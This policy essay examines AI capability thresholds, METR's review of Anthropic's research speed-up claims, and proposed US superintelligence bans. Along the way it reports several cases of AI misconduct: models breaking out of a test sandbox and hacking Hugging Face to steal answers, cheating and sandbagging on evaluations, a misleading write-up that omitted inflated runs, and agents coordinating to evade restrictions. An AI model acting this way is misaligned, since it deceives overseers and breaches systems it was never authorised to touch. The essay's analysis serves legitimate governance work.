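Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports on whether its models have reached dangerous levels. In the February 2026 report, it rated the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its small staff survey as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating from the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because there was no public sign that the model had automated a major field of research.

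The company then revised its policy three times in about ten weeks, with new versions taking effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. When a company changes a threshold shortly before reporting whether it has crossed it, its reports become harder to compare, though there can be good reasons for the change, particularly if the old threshold was vague.

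In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

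The public sentence was not false, but someone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" would not have guessed that the company's estimate was almost exactly 2, or that the company thought it might already have crossed the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its review of the report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold by then. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before models become dangerous.

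Anthropic's public position then changed quickly. On 2 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its review and its separate estimate of the speed-up on 5 November, and the next day Cotra concluded from that estimate that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

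A day later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's reason as "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than anything observed in current models. Zinner points out that this statement and the earlier one can both be true, since the earlier one was about a single model and this one was about where Anthropic's research is heading.

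Between August and November, Anthropic's judgment on the threshold went from "not yet" to "met", but the published figures hardly changed. The leading indicator in the private August report implied 1.97, and METR's main estimate in November, from a different measure, was 1.9. Anthropic mainly changed which part of the threshold it relied on.

### Whether an estimate of 1.9 crosses a line at 2

METR's estimate had a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that applies "when AI progress has doubled" gives different answers depending on which figure the regulator compares with 2:

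| Figure that the regulator uses | Value | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 1.5 | No |
| Central estimate | 1.9 | No |
| Upper end of the interval | 2.8 | Yes |
| Central estimate, with a forecast of 10 per cent growth in the speed-up | 2.1 | Yes |

If the interval keeps the same proportions as the estimate rises, a rule based on the upper end applies once the central estimate passes about 1.4, while a rule based on the lower end applies only once it passes about 2.5. A regulator could also set a minimum probability that the true figure is above 2 (a doubling). If the regulator treats the interval as a lopsided bell curve with 1.9 in the middle, that probability is about 40 per cent, so a rule requiring 25 per cent would apply, but one requiring more than 50 per cent would not.

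These readings also give companies different incentives. Under the upper-end rule, a company that measures badly has a wide interval and is covered sooner, so it has a reason to measure well. Under the lower-end rule, poor measurement helps a company avoid being covered. The drawback of the upper-end rule is that it will cover some companies whose progress has not doubled.

Of these readings, only a forecast can give notice before a doubling happens. Even a forecast of slight growth could be enough, since a speed-up of 1.9 has to grow by only a little over 5 per cent to reach 2. But a law would need to state how far ahead the company must look, because it might expect a doubling next month or in ten years. Somebody would also have to check the forecast. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts, but the company redacted the details, so the public cannot tell what the November determination was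 based on.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the margin of error. METR compared the recent pace with Anthropic's average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 10 per cent higher than METR's average, the speed-up falls to about 1.7. If AI was already making research 10 per cent faster during METR's comparison period, the speed-up over research without AI rises to about 2.1. Brinsa reports that METR considered whether Anthropic had been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase.

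The regulator would then have to decide which models to count. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not choices of this kind. METR wrote that an overall figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

It is also unclear how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for 80 per cent of the extra progress, in which case AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that share, overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast for AI alone to double it. In Cotra's summary, Anthropic's threshold is easier to meet, because it requires only that the doubling plausibly comes from AI. A statute that used "attributable to AI" without defining it would leave the company and the regulator to argue about what it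 meant.

Drafters could settle most of these points by naming the index, the comparison period, the models to include and the probability required. Anthropic's case was hard to judge partly because the public wording left many of these points open. Specifying an index that will still work in two years is harder, because the tests behind it become less informative as models improve.

### The Hugging Face breach

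An argument over OpenAI's thresholds began with an incident that the company disclosed in July 2026. Two of its models escaped from an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased research model.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). It had already reported it to the police when OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing days later. Several outside safety experts believed the models might have crossed OpenAI's critical level, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. By late July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had.

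The most relevant critical level is the one for cybersecurity. In the April 2025 framework, a model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The experts' case is strong in some respects, because the models attacked a real company from start to finish without being told to. That attack is more direct evidence of what the models can do in the world than a test score would be.

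The definition still leaves room for doubt. OpenAI could argue that one company is not "many" systems, that Hugging Face was not well defended by the standards of a bank or a power grid, or that one success does not show the models could do it again. However, Hugging Face's quick detection does not show that the models lacked the ability to break in, because they did break in. The dispute depends mostly on the words "well-defended" and "new", and no test quantifies either.

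OpenAI responded by deactivating and encrypting the research model and restricting researchers' access to it. It also stated that no model planned for upcoming release was involved. These steps are sensible but narrower than a pause in development, and the company took them without publicly settling whether the threshold applied. A company that both interprets a threshold and faces the consequences of crossing it has an obvious reason to leave that question open.

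American officials were meanwhile acting on their own view of what models could do. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that its capabilities resembled those that had prompted the earlier restrictions. Nolan writes that this happened "with few rules or transparency". Officials who decide case by case can respond to a capability that nobody specified in advance, but developers cannot know what will trigger a restriction until it is imposed.

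### Why tests miss abilities

The Hugging Face models displayed their ability in a way that was hard to overlook. But a threshold usually depends on a test, and a test can miss an ability the model has.

The simplest reason a test can understate a model's capabilities is weak elicitation. A rule might apply to any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. If a model completes 30 per cent with a basic set-up but 60 per cent with better tools and more attempts, whether the rule applies depends on how hard the testers tried. A company that would rather stay below the threshold has little reason to try hard, so a rule would have to specify how much effort testers must make as well as the score.

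Models also exceed the range that tests can measure. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. At the time METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. METR described the model's result as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks" and stopped giving precise estimates above that level.

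Five tasks are too few for a precise estimate. If a model tries each of them once and completes three, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could be from about 15 to 95 per cent. Adding longer tasks helps, but people have to do them first so that testers know how long they take. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons on METR's original tasks double every four months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow to 128 hours in a year, which is more than three weeks of full-time work for a person. If METR wanted three people to try each of 20 tasks of that length, the total would be almost four years of full-time work for one person.

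Anthropic has run into the same problem. Its best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish between its newest models, according to a blogger's reading of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report rated the risk "low", but the blogger thought Anthropic sounded noticeably less sure of this than before. The company now has to rely more on estimates of how fast research is progressing, which have all the difficulties described above.

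A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model had learned that high scores led to restrictions, it could sandbag the tests that trigger the rule. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a check for sandbagging in GPT-5 before its release. METR had an AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning, and the results helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The same review found many cases of GPT-5 cheating, which can inflate scores. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to rule out other ways the results might mislead.

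This method works only as long as a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing, and METR expected to need much more work as models improved. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed and might recognise tests more often than it had found. It also acknowledged that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

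Measuring how much AI helps human researchers avoids some of these problems but has its own. The obvious experiment is to take a list of developers' real tasks and randomly assign each to be done with or without AI. In a February progress report, METR (2026) explained why this was becoming harder. Developers kept some work out of the study because they expected AI to speed it up. AI might make half of a developer's tasks five times as fast and have no effect on the rest. If the developer withholds the faster half to avoid doing any of it by hand, the study will find no speed-up. Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, so each task may take longer even though the developer gets more done in a day. Timing individual tasks can therefore understate how much AI helps.

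METR's latest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The November update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes continued exponential progress on some abilities and weaker results on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

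This is reassuring about how soon AI could run research alone, but it makes a threshold harder to set. Training works best on tasks that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and these are also the easiest to score. A model could cross a threshold based on such tasks while still needing people to choose every project. A threshold based on the model's judgement would better match the worry about research without people, but testers would have to use their own judgement to score it, and a company could dispute every score. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests, though he thought much more work was needed, and he was not surprised that models fell short on them.

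### The case for using imperfect thresholds anyway

Defenders of capability thresholds reply that a threshold can be useful without being exact, because it forces a company to make a claim that others can dispute. Anthropic's case supports them. Without a threshold at 2, the company could have written only that its research was "significantly faster". Because Anthropic had to say whether it had crossed the threshold, METR had a definite claim to check, and readers eventually learned how the private wording differed from the public one. The threshold also gave Anthropic something specific to tell investors, in a document where a false statement can lead to legal liability.

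The reports built around these thresholds have also disclosed much other information. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of them at first, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The August report revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, which the company had no plans to sell. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the same report disclosed that, for eleven months, contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models had gone without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons.

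Sceptics can answer that the public learned only what Anthropic chose to release. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions partly by saying the details were commercially sensitive. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about the technology and its risks have come from AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Even METR, which is funded by donations, depends on those companies for access.

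A law could improve on this by giving a regulator the private version of each report and the evidence behind it. The regulator could then check whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair description, and the commercial details could stay secret from competitors. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would do something similar, but only once.

The defenders' argument is weaker as a case for thresholds in particular. The missing filters were a safeguard failure that no test of a model's capabilities would have revealed. The failure came to light because Anthropic was writing a broad account of its risks, and a law could require such an account whether or not any model had reached a stated level. A threshold adds a point at which the company must do more than report, and the disputes over Anthropic's 1.9 and OpenAI's "critical" level began over that point.

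## Bans on self-improving or superintelligent AI

In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which triggered extra safety requirements that the company had written for itself. Several proposals would go further and ban self-improving or superintelligent AI outright, one of them with prison sentences of up to 20 years. A company can tolerate some doubt about when it has to file a report, but its engineers would find the same doubt much harder to tolerate if a wrong guess were a crime.

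### What the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, a term generally used for AI that would surpass human reasoning, and would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would pause work on advanced AI and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. When Sanders announced the plan three weeks before the bill was introduced, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

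The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill they introduced defines it as AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A model might beat skilled people at 30 out of 100 kinds of intellectual work, equal them at 40 and fall short at the rest. It would probably be superintelligent under the first definition, since 70 out of 100 is a broad range, but not under the second, since it beats people at only 30.

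The difference in wording affects real products. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual term for AI that equals human reasoning. That remark would have helped a prosecutor under the first wording, but under the second OpenAI could reply that the model would have to surpass humans, not just equal them.

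Under either wording, someone has to decide which humans to compare the system with. Current models translate and program better than the average adult, but they beat the best specialists at fewer things. The result also depends on how finely one divides intellectual work into domains, since a model that is excellent at mathematics could outperform humans in one domain or in twenty.

The bill's second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for this ability directly, so an evaluator would have to infer it from narrower ones, such as breaking into computers or deceiving people. Two careful evaluators could draw different conclusions from the same results.

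The precursor traits are meant to identify a system before it gets that far. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and any one of them makes a system illegal. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

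The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even inside the company that built it. It would therefore cover the internal models that release-based rules miss. It would also cover people outside the leading AI companies, since a university that had downloaded a published model of this kind would possess it, and an investor in a start-up might be funding one.

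The pause is separate and easier to apply. It covers systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, which is also the European Union's main threshold. The EU imposes extra duties on developers who cross that threshold, whereas this bill would require them to stop work. The pause would begin at once and last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress could therefore prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the department, even if most members disliked the pause.

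Afterwards, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

Individuals who violated the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to Schlangen, the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

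If a developer trains a model to reason better and discovers during testing that it has also become very good at hacking, the developer now possesses a banned system that it never set out to build. Whether anyone has committed a crime depends on whether they knew this could happen. Few developers could say they didn't know after Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skill reportedly came from general improvements. The bill could therefore punish people for a gain they did not forecast in a particular model, on the grounds that gains of that kind had become foreseeable.

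It would also give developers a reason to avoid running the hacking test, although a jury might consider skipping the test reckless too. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors evidently expected some developers to find them after training. A clause protecting developers that promptly report such a discovery and lock the model away would fit that expectation better than the threat of prosecution.

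### Bills that forbid conduct or require testing

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act focuses more on what models and their operators do. Khanna gave CNBC a summary in late September 2026, before releasing any bill text. Stan reports that the bill would ban models that "recursively self-improve", as well as models that, without human involvement, change their main goals or the controls that contain them or shut them down. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

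The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors would work inside each laboratory and report directly to the agency. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing models. Khanna based the plan on talks with safety organisations, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence.

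Khanna's criminal penalties are much narrower than those in the Sanders-Casar bill. They would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and to people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. An engineer can more easily tell whether she has switched off a log than whether the model she is working on can "greatly accelerate" research. The knowledge requirement would also protect someone whose model has capabilities nobody expected, at least until those capabilities are discovered.

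In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a more cautious bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which would create a federal testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Congress Docket, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of these systems, but Congress would have to approve it. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. The Senate has not debated the bill.

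Hawley and Blumenthal also define superintelligence, as a system that can work for long periods without people, think at least as well as humans in most fields, and potentially modify itself in ways that get around human control. Their bill would have federal evaluators assess how likely AI is to reach that point, but would not ban such a system. The programme would also prepare options for Congress, which include "potential nationalization", according to the text on Congress.wiki. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would recommend a permanent framework.

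A poor definition does less damage in this bill because it affects what evaluators look for rather than who goes to prison. If the evaluators found that a system with only two of the three properties was dangerous, they could tell Congress. But the definition alone would not stop anyone from building the system.

Another way to avoid defining superintelligence is to restrict what people need to build it. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would pause the construction of AI data centres. An inspector can see whether a company is building one, but the pause would also affect ordinary uses of AI, and dangerous research could still be done in existing data centres.

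The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes a similar approach in more detail. It describes superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, a much higher bar than in the American bills. This description explains the treaty's purpose, but inspectors would not use it as a test. Governments would instead limit the scale of training, track the chips used for it, and prohibit certain kinds of research. Limiting training by scale avoids the need to define dangerous AI systems, but the treaty still has to define which research on algorithms is dangerous. The agreement would last until people had found ways to make superintelligence safe, potentially for decades.

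### Red lines in international statements

A red line is a limit whose crossing is forbidden or calls for a drastic response. Scientists proposed one for self-improvement before the American bills were written. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings about the risks of advanced AI. Their statement proposed that no system should be "able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approved the step and helped with it. This limit expressly covered creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The statement also proposed red lines against seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these dangers.

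The scientists called for methods that would make these red lines measurable before there was a serious risk of crossing them. They did not claim that inspectors could already enforce the red lines.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its more than 200 initial signatories included Nobel laureates and former heads of state. Its organisers offered examples of red lines, including a ban on AI that can replicate or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, but the call itself did not set a list of prohibitions. The Rome Declaration followed in July 2026.

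The Global Call's example differs from the Beijing wording in three ways. It adds the word "significantly", which sensibly allows small improvements, but someone would have to define how large an improvement must be to count. It requires human authorisation instead of approval and assistance, so a person may only need to give permission, without taking part in the work. It also omits the Beijing statement's explicit reference to new systems. That could matter because an AI system that trains a better successor does not change its own weights, so a company could argue that the system has not improved "itself".

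Loose wording helps a public appeal because people who disagree about details can all sign it and leave governments to negotiate the exact terms. But governments first have to want an agreement, and President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. He described superintelligence as a race that the United States had to win.

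### Five kinds of automated research

Applying all these definitions to the same activities shows how much they differ. The five cases below run from routine software to research without people:

1. A search program tries thousands of combinations of training settings and keeps the one that works best.
2. A language model writes most of a laboratory's code, while engineers assign the tasks and review the results.
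3. A model writes problems and worked answers, and researchers use them to train its successor.
4. A researcher gives an agent a question in the evening, and it designs and runs experiments until morning.
5. An AI system chooses what to study, runs the experiments, trains a successor and hands the work to it, with nobody making decisions along the way.

The first four cases are already part of AI development. Researchers have automated the tuning of settings for years, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* gives figures for work that AI does more independently. By August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was completing 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported the following month that its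 systems routinely completed research tasks that would take employees days. The fifth case has not happened at any company that has reported on its work.

| Case | Sanders-Casar, research trait | Khanna's bill | Beijing statement | Global Call example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning settings | Only if automating any part of research counts | No | No | No |
| Writing most of the code | Probably | Only on a broad reading | No | No |
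| Making a successor's training data | Depends on how much it helps | Only on a broad reading | Probably not | No, if a person authorised it |
| Running experiments overnight | Very probably | Only on a broad reading | Unclear | No, if a person authorised it |
| Unattended research loop | Yes | Yes, until the agency approves it | Yes | Possibly not, if a person authorised it |

Most of the uncertainty about the Sanders-Casar bill comes from the word "automate". If it means automating the whole process of AI research, it covers only the fifth case. If automating any part is enough, it could cover a tuning program that nobody considers dangerous, provided the program counts as an AI system. The bill's other term, "greatly accelerate", probably would not cover such a program. If tuning takes a tenth of a project's time and the program makes it instant, the whole project goes only about 1.1 times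 as fast.

A model that writes most of a laboratory's code more plausibly meets the bill's "greatly accelerate" wording. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast describes a company with many models, a large staff and a growing supply of computing power, whereas the bill applies to a system. A prosecutor would therefore have to show how much of the speed-up any one model was capable of producing.

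The bill also applies to a system based on what it can do, regardless of how it is used. A model that could run the whole research loop would be illegal even if its owner used it only to fix bugs. This prevents a company from keeping a dangerous system by promising to limit its use. It also means the company has to find out everything the model can do before it knows whether possessing the model is legal.

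Khanna's summary has the opposite problem. It depends on what a model does, which auditors can observe, but "recursively self-improve" has no agreed meaning. Only the fifth case would count under Anthropic's strict usage, while the broader usage of Genewein and colleagues would also include the third and possibly the second and fourth.

The Beijing statement is hard to apply to the overnight agent. A person approved the experiments but gave no assistance while asleep, and it is unclear whether choosing the question beforehand counts as assistance. The phrase "able to" adds another difficulty, because an agent with the passwords to start a large training run is able to improve a model without approval, even if it never tries. A company could remove that ability by taking away the passwords, so this red line could partly become a rule about access, which is much easier to inspect than a rule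 about intelligence.

The most worrying gap is in the Global Call, which might allow an unattended self-improvement loop. A research director could authorise the loop once, leave it running for six months, and argue that every later model came from an explicitly authorised process. To prevent this, a rule would need to require separate approval for each successor. It would also have to define approval as more than a formal sign-off, because a director who reads a one-page summary of ten thousand experiments may not know what she is approving.

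The superintelligence definitions mostly miss all five cases. Even the system running the loop in the fifth case would not be superintelligent under the Sanders-Casar bill's first definition or under Hawley and Blumenthal's if it were brilliant at AI research but poor at most other intellectual work. The British bill that Perrigo reported also seeks to ban superintelligent AI, but it would have the same gap unless it covered precursors too. A ban on superintelligence could apply to what the loop eventually produced, but much of the dangerous acceleration might already have happened by then.

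The Sanders-Casar pause does not distinguish between the five cases. It would stop a company from going ahead with a run of more than 10²⁵ operations whether or not its researchers used AI. If a company instead ran an unattended loop through hundreds of much smaller, separate runs, only the precursor ban would prohibit it.

### Whether the bill outlaws AI already in use

Schlangen argues that the Sanders-Casar bill would make today's leading systems illegal because of what future ones might do. He relies partly on the sponsors' press release introducing the bill, which warned that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits. He also points out that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

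The charge looks largely right, at least on the bill's natural reading. Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, so they clearly had the hacking trait. In Epoch AI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol may have been deceptive when its write-up left out the repeated training runs that had inflated its results. A capacity to deceive is also a very low bar, because almost any chatbot that can play a dishonest character in a story could mislead someone. An agent that rewrites its own instructions between tasks arguably modifies its own functions. A company might successfully argue that its system lacks one of these traits, but it would have to do so for every trait.

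AI developers would also find it hard to comply by removing a model's ability to speed up research. That ability comes largely from being good at programming and reasoning, which are also what customers pay for. Gun manufacturers had an easier task under the 1994 American ban on assault weapons. The ban listed features such as folding stocks and bayonet mounts, and manufacturers responded by selling similar rifles without them.

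Some supporters would reply that the bill is meant to stop present systems. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped human control and hacked other companies. It also describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinating to break the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. Casar argues in the release that Congress should immediately ban systems "too powerful to control". The release also says that OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" under certain conditions and that Anthropic and Meta had made similar commitments. On this view, those conditions have now been met, and the law would require the companies to stop as they promised.

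*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes supporters of a ban who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of them thinks that the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". If that is true, a ban would be worthwhile even though it would outlaw several useful products.

This reply answers the charge of carelessness, but the sponsors still need to explain the bill's scope. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Both can be consistent with the bill if smaller and more specialised systems remain legal. But a voter who heard "superintelligence ban" might not expect it to outlaw a coding assistant that thousands of companies already use.

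A second answer is that experts can settle the borderline cases. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's observation that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. American drug law, for example, can treat a new chemical as illegal if it is "substantially similar" to a banned one, and chemists argue in court over what that means. The proposed department would have a scientific advisory board and could publish tests for each precursor trait.

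Timing weakens this answer. The pause would begin before the department had any staff, and unless the precursor ban started later, prosecutors and juries would have to interpret the traits before the department could. An expert ruling is much more useful to an engineer before training a model than during a criminal trial. The sponsors could fix this by delaying the criminal penalties until the department had published its tests. The pause could stay in force meanwhile, because it depends on a number that developers can estimate beforehand and so needs much less interpretation.

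The petition also argues that waiting for precision could mean acting too late, because a system may be beyond control by the time anyone can prove it is superintelligent. METR's experience gives this some support, since it published its estimate of a doubling only after the doubling had probably happened. The argument is a good reason to start a ban early, but it does not show where to draw the line. It would justify stopping overnight experiments, and a sufficiently worried legislator could use it to stop automated tuning too. Supporters still need another reason for choosing a particular line.

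Casar later proposed a narrower law. The day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. He then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on that subject alone should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican support. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill. A narrower bill would avoid the arguments about deception and weapons, but it would rely entirely on the trait about automating or accelerating research, or on a new definition of recursive self-improvement, which the larger bill doesn't define.

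Other opponents object to more than the definitions. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called a ban on advances in AI a "profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs and productivity gains. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a "more measured approach". The AI researcher Gary Marcus wants a federal AI agency and thinks a pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) rejected a permanent ban imposed by one country alone. Better definitions would not satisfy him, because he objects to how long the ban lasts and whom it binds. On the second point, the sponsors answer that the bill also directs the government to seek international agreements, though the American ban would not depend on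 them.

The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti notes. That leaves time to change its wording, and the most useful change would be to specify whether "automate" means automating some of AI research or all of it.

### What AI researchers thought of red lines

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger asked 25 people who build AI where such a line should go, in interviews during August and September 2025. The participants came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. The interviews let participants explain their reasons, which a questionnaire often does not, but 25 selected people are too few to show what the whole field believes.

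Twenty of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly expected models to get better at coding and mathematics and gradually develop from assistants into autonomous AI developers. They disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who know more about current systems but also work in places where belief in rapid progress is common.

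The participants split over whether regulators should set red lines. One obstacle was the "specification problem", the study's term for the difficulty of stating a red line precisely enough that people can tell when an AI system has crossed it. Gradual change, which most participants predicted, makes this harder. If an agent needs a little less supervision every month, it is hard to say in which month it stopped being an assistant. After the interviews, the share of Anthropic's research work done under only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent, which is a change of this kind, though a fast one.

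Researchers can worry about automated research and still doubt a red line, since those in the study agreed that it is dangerous but not on where to forbid it. Opponents of a ban therefore can't cite the study to claim that researchers think the danger is imaginary, nor can supporters cite it to claim that researchers back a ban.

Almost all the participants favoured transparency measures, probably partly because mistakes in applying them do less harm. Wrongly requiring a company to report an overnight experiment wastes an afternoon of someone's time, whereas wrongly banning the experiment could stop useful work or send someone to prison. Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their most advanced coding and research systems for internal use. A red line would be of little use if nobody outside the organisation knew that the system existed.

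## The argument that such rules cannot be written in advance

The specification problem that AI researchers raised about red lines also affects milder laws, because a reporting duty has to begin somewhere too. As a general argument against rules on unexpected gains, it runs as follows:

1. A fair and enforceable rule has to state beforehand what sets it off.
2. An unexpected gain is, by definition, one that nobody described beforehand.
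3. A rule could use a proxy instead, but any proxy will come apart from the danger as technology and incentives change.
4. So any rule will either miss the danger or catch harmless work.

If the argument is sound, better drafting will not help, because it applies to any wording a legislature could choose.

### How much a law has to settle beforehand

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content legislators fix before people act, from standards, whose content a court decides afterwards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argued that rules take more work to write, because somebody has to study the problem first, but standards take more work to use, because drivers have to guess what a court will decide and each court has to work it out afresh.

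Rules are therefore cheaper than standards for conduct that happens often. If working out a good rule costs $10 million, and applying a standard once costs $500,000 in legal advice and court time, the rule pays for itself after about 20 uses. A speed limit applies to thousands of drivers every week, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a rule about them may be out of date before it has applied 20 times. On cost alone, a standard suits frontier AI better than it suits most things the law covers.

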